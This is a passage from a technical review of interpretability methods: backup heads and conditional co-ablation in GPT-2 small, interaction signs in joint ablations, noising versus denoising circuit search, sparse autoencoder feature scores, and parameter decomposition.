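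4. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3. Rank the heads by this growth.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, if the model gives "John" a probability of 0.9 and "Mary" 0.1, and ablating a head lowers only the logit of "John", by 0.1, the size is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0009$. If the same ablation lowers that logit by 1 after the name movers are removed, the size is 0.09, so the head's growth is $0.09 - 0.0009 = 0.0891$.

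The change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the known set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method measures only their total, so some may cancel out. On the name task, the pairs contained most of the useful information, since a version of the method that used only pairs ranked the heads almost as well. That version needed twice as many runs.

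#### Why the intact network may not be enough

A small example in the paper proves that a backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit until something fails. Let $q$ be 1 while the known set is present and 0 once it has gone. Two other units, $b$ and $n$, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

$$z = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

While $q$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating $b$ or $n$ changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero, so any score calculated from a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must be the same for both. Once $q$ is 0, the output equals $b$. The backup, $b$, keeps the output at 1, and ablating it as well brings the output to 0. Ablating $n$ instead still changes nothing.

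The proof doesn't cover denoising, which starts from a different input, or scores that compare one head with another. Comparing heads works well on the name task. The table shows how well several rankings separate the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so 0.5 is chance.

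| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| AtP*, the best ordinary gradient score for the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| How closely the head's activity follows the name movers' in the intact network | 0.93 |

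The third row is much lower than the fourth because heads that mattered all along also have large effects after the name movers are ablated, and the subtraction removes the effect they already had. The last row shows that most of these backups can be found without ablation, although the experimenter still has to know which heads are the name movers. Conditional co-ablation has a clearer advantage within the last three layers, which contain all eight backups. It scores 0.909 there, compared with 0.776 for similarity of activity.

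Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backup heads rank in the top eight, and six rank in the top 20. Keeping the normalisation at its original scale raises the AUC to 0.983, because rescaling had made the effects of unrelated heads seem to grow.

#### What joint removal reveals on the name task

The same experiments compare joint losses with sums of separate losses. The intact model's average logit difference was 2.57.

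| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all the name movers together reveals no more than removing them one by one, and the same is true of the backups. The extra damage appears only when both groups are removed together, so an experimenter who tested each group separately would conclude that neither mattered much.

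The documented backup heads account for only part of the repair. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct effect on the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. It also raised the combined direct effect of the remaining 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of about 1.17. Those 133 heads include the negative name movers, which suppress "John" less after the removal.

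#### Does the starting set matter?

The ranking depends on which heads the experimenter removes first, not just on how much damage their removal does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests this by drawing 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best match the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets first gives an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers.

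This is good evidence that the growth is specific, but it also means the method needs a suitable starting set. One name mover is enough on this task. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74. For a new behaviour, an experimenter may not know any of the main components, and single ablation may not find them, since masking lowers their scores too. Denoising could help, since it ranks the three name movers highest in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Neither paper tests the two methods in sequence.

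#### Weaker results elsewhere

Other tests give less reason to prefer conditional co-ablation. One removes the name movers and holds a chosen group of heads at their original outputs, so they can't respond to the removal. Holding conditional co-ablation's top eight heads lowers the logit difference by 0.90, and holding the documented backups lowers it by 0.57. But holding AtP*'s top eight, none of which is a documented backup, lowers it by 1.36, so a large drop doesn't show that the held heads are backups.

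A further test compares removing the name movers and the method's top eight heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. On average, the two resulting logit differences for a prompt are 0.99 apart. The gap is 1.24 when eight random heads replace the method's top eight, so the match is only slightly better than chance.

No list of documented backups exists for models other than GPT-2 small, so the paper uses a different test in eight other models. It takes the four strongest induction heads in each model, adds ten heads chosen by the method being tested, and measures how much removing them all harms the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Removing heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times that of random heads, compared with 4.20 times for heads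 chosen by single ablation and 6.86 times for AtP*. Conditional co-ablation therefore had no overall advantage over AtP*, which is computed without the damaged network. Greater damage also doesn't prove that a head is a backup, because removing a head that was already important does damage too.

### Do the backup heads really take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers first hardly changed the effects of three of the four backups that most resemble them. Their results for all eight backups, with losses given in logit difference, show which backups' effects changed.

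| Head | Loss when ablated alone | Loss once the name movers have gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Of the four heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10), only 10.6 matters noticeably more after the name movers are removed, even though all four seem the most natural substitutes. The largest changes are in 10.2, which attends to both names equally, and 11.2, which attends mostly to the subject and hurts performance on the task in the intact model.

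This seems to conflict with how well conditional co-ablation finds the backups. The two designs differ in that conditional co-ablation replaces a head's output with zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace it with the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. This probably isn't the main reason for the different results, because conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.961 when it used randomly drawn outputs instead of zero. But those outputs came from random positions in random prompts, so the test doesn't settle the question.

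The choice of measure seems more important. Conditional co-ablation measures changes to the whole output in either direction, while the table shows only the difference between the two names. For each documented backup, less than 1% of the effect that conditional co-ablation measures lies in that difference. A head could start to change the logits of many other tokens, or raise the logits of both names equally, without helping the model choose between "John" and "Mary".

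The AUC can also be good without every backup responding. But six of the eight are in the top 20, so at least one of the three heads that hardly change in the table must be among those six. The logit difference is more relevant for an experimenter who wants to know which heads restore the right answer, and by that measure about half of the eight are backups.

### Removing more heads can do less damage

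Removing more components doesn't always do more damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the name-task circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68 and did less damage than removing the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads reverses when the circuit is removed. They help while the circuit is intact, since removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. But removing them after the circuit is gone raises it by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, or −2.52.

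Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all 144 heads take their values from the altered sentence, the end of the prompt contains no trace of the original names. The model then gives the same output as it would for the altered sentence, and the 3.68 logits are its entire preference for "John" over "Mary" relative to that output. Removing only the circuit gives a joint removal score of 4.75, so the model does worse than it would with no information about the original names. This score can't be the circuit's share of the model's performance, because it is larger than the total.

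### Combining noising and denoising

Another way to find redundant parts, which doesn't require a known set, is to exploit the different weaknesses of noising and denoising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* does this for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

Most automatic searches for circuits use noising, which can miss part of an OR gate. If two edges feed the gate, a step-by-step search replaces the value on the first edge, finds no change and discards that edge. It then replaces the value on the second edge and the signal disappears, so it keeps that edge. If it had started with the second edge, it would have kept the first. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients in the intact network can miss both edges.

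Denoising recovers both edges of an OR gate but has the same trouble with AND gates. The combined method therefore runs the search both ways and compares the results:

- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately.

The paper checks these labels on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one edge into an OR gate did little damage. Removing two edges into an ADDER gate did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same known function, as one would expect if those heads can replace each other, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

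The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. The paper addresses this by giving both circuits the same number of edges, which is an assumption about the right cutoff. The share of edges in each gate type also varies with the search method. A step-by-step search found nearly equal numbers of edges in all three types, but a method that learns which edges to keep found far more in ADDER gates. We therefore can't infer from these results how common OR gates are in GPT-2 small.

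Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, so the combined search captured more of what the model could use. The combined search's results also varied less between random seeds. The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, as one would expect, because a circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to work. The paper acknowledges that this result makes their practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

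Even the combined search misses a backup that is inactive on the normal input. Conditional co-ablation can find such a backup, but only if it starts from a suitable set.

### What the sign of a joint effect means

For two components that each help the model, a positive interaction suggests that one can replace the other, so removing either does little damage while the other remains. A negative interaction suggests that one depends on the other. If $b$ only processes the output of $a$, removing $a$ makes $b$ useless, and removing both does no more damage than removing $a$ alone.

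The name task provides a check, because its S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of those earlier heads. The strongest interaction was between heads 5.5 and 8.6. Removing them separately caused losses of 1.08 and 1.21 logits, and removing both caused a loss of 1.79, about half a logit less than the sum.

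The rule fails when one of the components harms the task. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers performance by 1.21 logits, while removing negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25. These separate effects nearly cancel, but removing both heads lowers performance by about 0.6 logits. Much of the harm from head 10.7 depends on head 8.6, so removing 10.7 helps less once 8.6 is gone. The interaction is therefore positive even though neither head can replace the other.

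Two components can also be partly in sequence and partly interchangeable, and their interaction then shows only the net result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose an ending above 32. Earlier work had described these layers as a chain, and the first MLP layer's negative interactions with each of the next three fit that description. But removing the second layer lowered performance by 0.37 logits, removing the third lowered it by 0.52, and removing both lowered it by 1.11. These two layers appear to overlap in function, and their separate scores understate their joint effect.

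A negative interaction can also arise because the measure is bounded. If accuracy can fall by at most 90 percentage points and removing either component alone lowers it by 80, removing both can't lower it by 160, however the components are connected.

#### Is Geneformer redundant?

These distinctions affect how to interpret a study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed learned features in groups of three and measured how features in a late layer changed. Each group had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, mostly annotated for the same biological process. On average, removing two features together had 0.74 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results. For three features, the ratio was 0.59. Kendiukhov concludes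 that the model is highly redundant, and that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

Of 5,000 measured effects on late features, only 7 were larger than the sum of the effects of single removals, and 94% were smaller. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the features could replace one another. Removing one would then do little and removing all three would do much more, so the ratios would be above 1. Because each group contains features from three successive depths, a simpler explanation is that the later features partly depend on the earlier ones.

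The confusion is understandable, because the sign of the interaction reverses when we add features instead of removing them. Adding two copies of the same information to a model helps less than the sum of what each adds alone, which statisticians call redundancy. Removing both copies from a complete network does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Kendiukhov also infers from the lack of larger-than-additive effects that Geneformer has no AND gates, which need several features at once. But removing an AND gate's inputs gives smaller-than-additive effects, which is what the study found.

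The measure itself might explain much of the result. Kendiukhov reports each effect as Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose three removals have separate, fully additive effects that vary independently from cell to cell, with the same average and spread. Removing two doubles the average change but multiplies its standard deviation by only $\sqrt{2}$. If that is the standard deviation in the formula, the ratio to the sum is

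$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.71 \quad \text{for two features, and} \quad \frac{\sqrt{3}}{3} \approx 0.58 \quad \text{for three}$$

These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. This explanation would be weaker if the standard deviation used were that of the activations themselves. Either way, repeating the analysis with plain average changes would better test whether the effects add up.

### Searching for the backup of a whole circuit

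Some searches for backups find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word like "storm". The paper measured this as the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of nouns for things.

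EAP-IG ranked the edges of each model by a gradient-based estimate of how much each edge affects the output. Reproducing 85% of the effect took 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. But removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges left less than 10% of the effect in every model. Removing other groups of 20 edges caused no comparable drop.

Punzo and colleagues then removed these core edges, or the whole circuit, and ran the search again on what was left, but found no strong backup circuit. The method resembles conditional co-ablation, except that the starting set came from the search itself. The result is evidence that some behaviours have no second circuit that can take over.

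It doesn't rule out backups for individual parts of the circuit. In all four models, one of the most important edges carries the input to the first MLP layer, where the difference between the two kinds of verb is already visible. Cutting that edge may keep that information from reaching every later component, including any backups. Similarly, the backups for the name movers in the name task depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers themselves. A fairer search for late backups would remove only the late parts of the animacy circuit.

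The result also applies only to sentences the models succeeded on, and the search used approximate scores. Punzo and colleagues caution that their circuits may not be complete or unique.

### Is the damage specific to the task?

Removing a group of components can destroy a model's performance on a task even if the group has little to do with that task in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the name task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half the examples.

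Zeroing a circuit usually lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random group with the same number of heads and MLP layers, so most of the circuits were necessary by this standard. Boolean logic was the main exception. Li and Subramani then measured accuracy on each task after zeroing the circuits of other tasks. For circuits chosen with EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' circuits did on average. For circuits chosen with another method, relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points.

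The circuits had so little specific effect because they shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits included the same 14 MLP layers and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker. Removing a group like this would damage almost any task, so a large joint loss is weak evidence of how the model does addition or chooses a name. For this reason, the matched wrong sets in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and the circuits of unrelated tasks are both better controls than random heads.

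The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. When neurons were selected with EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than zeroing other tasks' neurons. With relevance patching, the difference was 26.8 points. The name task was an exception, since zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Few neurons recurred from one example to the next, however. A task's circuit contained a median of only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 89% of the heads and MLP layers under EAP-IG.

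## Does the answer depend on how the network is divided into parts?

Li and Subramani found contrasting results for neurons and for whole heads and MLP layers in the same models. An ablation score is always relative to one way of dividing the network into parts, and another division can give a different answer.

Suppose a concept adds 1.0 to a model's logit difference, and an experimenter keeps every component with an effect of at least 0.3. If one feature carries the concept, it scores 1.0 and the experimenter keeps it. A finer division might split the concept evenly across ten features. If their effects add, each scores 0.1 and the experimenter discards them all, although the network's computation is the same. This is milder than the dilution across copied inputs, because the ten scores still add up to 1.0.

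### How sparse autoencoders divide activations

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers score learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that finds such features. It takes the list of numbers $h$ at one point in a language model and approximates it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is. There are usually many more features than numbers in $h$, but the SAE is trained so that only a few are active at once. Ablating a feature usually means setting $f_i$ to zero. The approximation is never perfect, and the difference between $h$ and the approximation is called the SAE's error term.

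The experimenter chooses the number of features, and this affects what each feature represents. A small SAE might have one feature for animals, while a larger one might have separate features for dogs, birds and fish, which is called feature splitting. Training favours the narrower features because they can fit each text more closely with fewer of them active. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, in the extreme case, there could be a separate feature for every training example.

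How the split affects ablation scores depends on when the features are active. If ten narrow features are active on different prompts, the dog feature might score 1.0 on prompts about dogs and 0 elsewhere. Its average score is 0.1, but its full effect is visible on the prompts about dogs. If all ten features are active on the same prompts and contribute equally, each scores 0.1 on every prompt, and the full effect appears only when the experimenter removes them together.

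Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to imitate an MLP layer. They compared a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer to one with about 32,000, and 57% of the smaller transcoder's active features had more than one close match in the larger one.

Even SAEs of the same size can divide a model differently. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Fewer than 4% of the features matched. Two experimenters whose SAEs differed only in the random seed could therefore rank almost entirely different features of the same model.

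### What do ablation scores for these features show?

Researchers often choose features by correlating their activity with the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, and then ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why the two steps can disagree. Suppose a model's activations contain the same number twice, so that the second copy is redundant in the way a Fahrenheit reading is beside a Celsius one, and the model's output uses only the second copy. A regression on the first copy predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising the first copy alone doesn't change the output.

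Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Ordinary prompts can't determine what happens when an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary, because two networks could agree on every such prompt and still respond differently. An experimenter with access to the network can use its gradient instead. If $\Delta(H)$ is the change an intervention makes to the activations $H$, and $F$ is the output, the estimated effect is

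$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Guo and colleagues tested this on one layer each of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while a regression on feature activity did so in 17–35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no effect for features that were inactive at that token, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

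In an illustrative example chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on feature activity ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Zeroing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

These results are good evidence that gradients can predict ablation effects. But a feature's gradient, like the effect of ablating it alone, can be zero when another feature masks it.

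#### Features that match but never activate

A feature can also score zero because it isn't active when its supposed concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a small network that had to encode 32 concepts in 8 numbers and represented 22 of them well. Bal knew the true direction of each concept and could therefore check which SAE feature matched it best.

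In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring sign. But two of the matched features were never active in 500 tests with the concept present, so ablating them changed nothing. The same was true of 3 of 18 matches in a deliberately worse SAE. Bal calls these matches causally inert.

All five cases had the same cause. The network had stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line, and both concepts matched the same SAE feature. Feature activity can't be negative, so the feature was active for only one of them. Ablating the feature had no effect on the other concept. But in one case, forcing the feature's activity to a negative value raised that concept's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

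The network did represent these concepts, so the zeros apply only to the matched features. Other features may have carried the concepts, since Bal ablated only the best-matching feature for each.

Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5. One of those matches was inert, but seven are too few to estimate how often matches are inert. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Some of those matches were weak, but they suggest that a division can merge concepts as well as split them. Removing a merged feature could do a lot of damage without showing which concept mattered.

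#### Robust and fragile features

Borobia and colleagues asked whether features that survive pruning matter more. Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models before and after pruning, then compared the 100 features that matched best across the two versions (robust) with the 100 that matched worst (fragile). They ablated each feature and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average change was 0.695 for robust features and 0.696 for fragile ones. The gap was at most 1.2% in all six comparisons, and they conclude that surviving pruning does not predict importance.

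The SAE's approximation error could also explain why the totals are so similar. The procedure replaced the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, minus the ablated feature, and compared the result with the untouched model. The SAE for Gemma 3 1B left about 37% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the approximation alone could have changed the output substantially. If it accounted for 0.690 of each total, the features' own effects would be 0.005 and 0.006. The second would be 20% larger than the first, but the totals would differ by only about 0.1%.

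This is plausible because only 64 of the 9,216 features were active at any one token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Borobia and colleagues give no figure for the approximation alone, so the near-equality is weak evidence about the features. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the SAE's error term back during the ablation.

### Dividing the weights instead

SAEs divide the numbers a network computes. Parameter decomposition divides the weights that compute them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

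$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. The parts must add up to the original weights, which limits how freely the method can invent them. A separate trained network assigns each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. The method then multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. The output should stay the same for every combination of the $r_c$, so a part is unimportant only if the network can lose it alongside any selection of the other unimportant parts. A penalty on $\sum_c g_c^p$, with $p$ above 0, keeps the importances low.

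This rule handles the ten-way split differently from single ablation. If ten parts each contribute 0.1, ablating all of them removes a total contribution of 1.0, so they can't all be unimportant. If the output has to stay exact, all ten need an importance of 1 and the penalty is 10, whereas a single part that did the same work would have a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours merging them, provided one reading direction and one writing direction are enough.

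Under this rule, two parts also count as important when their effects cancel. If they push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not.

#### Random and adversarial removal

No one can test every combination, so the 2025 method draws the $r_c$ at random, which can miss rare but damaging combinations. Suppose ten parts can each produce the whole output, which can't exceed 1, and all ten have an importance of 0. The output falls only if the ten random numbers add up to less than 1. This happens about once in 3.6 million draws, so it would almost never occur during training.

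The 2026 method therefore also searches for the most harmful combination, using gradient ascent on the $r_c$. In this example, the search would push all ten numbers towards 0 and the output would collapse. Bushnaq and colleagues found that if training didn't include such a search, an adversary could find removals that made the model perform worse than random guessing.

#### Two duplicate parts

Neither paper plants duplicate parts in a network to see what happens, but the training objective allows some predictions. Let $A$ and $B$ each be enough to produce the full output of 1, as in the saturation case earlier. The 2026 method lowers $p$ steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 during training, which changes how it should divide the credit:

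| Importance of $A$ and $B$ | Lowest output under allowed removals | Penalty at $p = 2$ | Penalty at $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Scoring both parts as unimportant fails, because an adversary can then remove both. This is an advantage over ablating one part at a time, which would give each a score of zero. But the objective doesn't require the method to credit both parts. Sharing the credit gives the lowest loss early in training, but once $p$ drops below 1, giving it all to one part gives a lower loss. The other part can then have an importance of 0, although the network uses both.

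The 2026 method has another penalty that complicates this, because it rises slightly faster than the number of times a part is important. If the method credits $A$ at 1,000 token positions, the penalty is $1000 \times \log_2 1001$, or about 9,970. If it credits $A$ at 500 of them and $B$ at the other 500, the total penalty is about 8,970. The method might therefore credit $A$ on some inputs and $B$ on others, even if the network processes all of them the same way.

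If $B$ is a backup that acts only when $A$ is missing, $B$ could get the credit even though the network normally uses $A$. Keeping either part preserves the output and incurs the same penalty, so the objective doesn't favour $A$. An importance of 0 therefore means that the network can do without a part while the important ones remain, but the intact network may still use it.

#### What the experiments found

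The 2025 method recovered the known parts of several small test networks. In one of them, a layer passed two numbers through unchanged, a job that needs only two parts. The method found two, although 20 were available. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey chose this test because an activation-based method can keep splitting such a layer into finer features.

The 2026 method extended this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. When up to eight times as many parts were available, the number in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000 (counted differently from the 10,000), whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that the method resists splitting.

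The parts often span several attention heads. One head in the second layer mostly attended to the previous token, and several others did so to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer's query parts (which help set the attention scores) one at a time. Removing only one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and that part had weights in several heads. Ablating the heads separately would split this behaviour among them.

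However, the guarantee that unimportant parts can be removed holds only loosely. A search for harmful removals moved the output probabilities by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160, on the same kind of scale that Borobia and colleagues used. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary could add up tiny amounts of noise from many idle parts. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, so the experimenter still has to choose a cut-off.

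The division also varies from run to run. When researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of parts.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

A network can also be divided into the connections between its components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits made of these connections in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy from earlier in a sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The sequences used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, with a mixed control as a fifth condition. Three searches per condition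 in each model gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways, because connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between bands also worked. Even repeated searches within the same band returned different circuits.

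Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant routes, like the OR gates discussed earlier, so small differences between inputs can determine which route the search keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the rules. The study doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

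The level of detail in the test also changed a circuit's measured accuracy. Suppose a circuit includes 3 of a head's 100 outgoing connections. A strict test keeps only those 3, while a looser test keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so most of a circuit's measured accuracy can come from connections that the search had discarded.

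Rankings at different levels, such as heads and connections, aren't directly comparable. A head with an effect of 1.0 may act through ten connections with effects of 0.1 each, so the head ranks high and none of its connections do. To compare the two rankings, an experimenter could remove all ten connections together and check whether their combined effect matches the head's. If two lists of connections differ, the experimenter can test each list on the inputs used to find the other to see whether the difference matters.

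Makou and colleagues also recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This finds the stable part of a circuit, but it can bring back the problem with the ten-way split. If any one of ten connections is enough and each search keeps one at random, three searches pick the same connection at least twice only 28% of the time. The other 72% of the time, the majority rule discards all ten, even though the network needs one of them.
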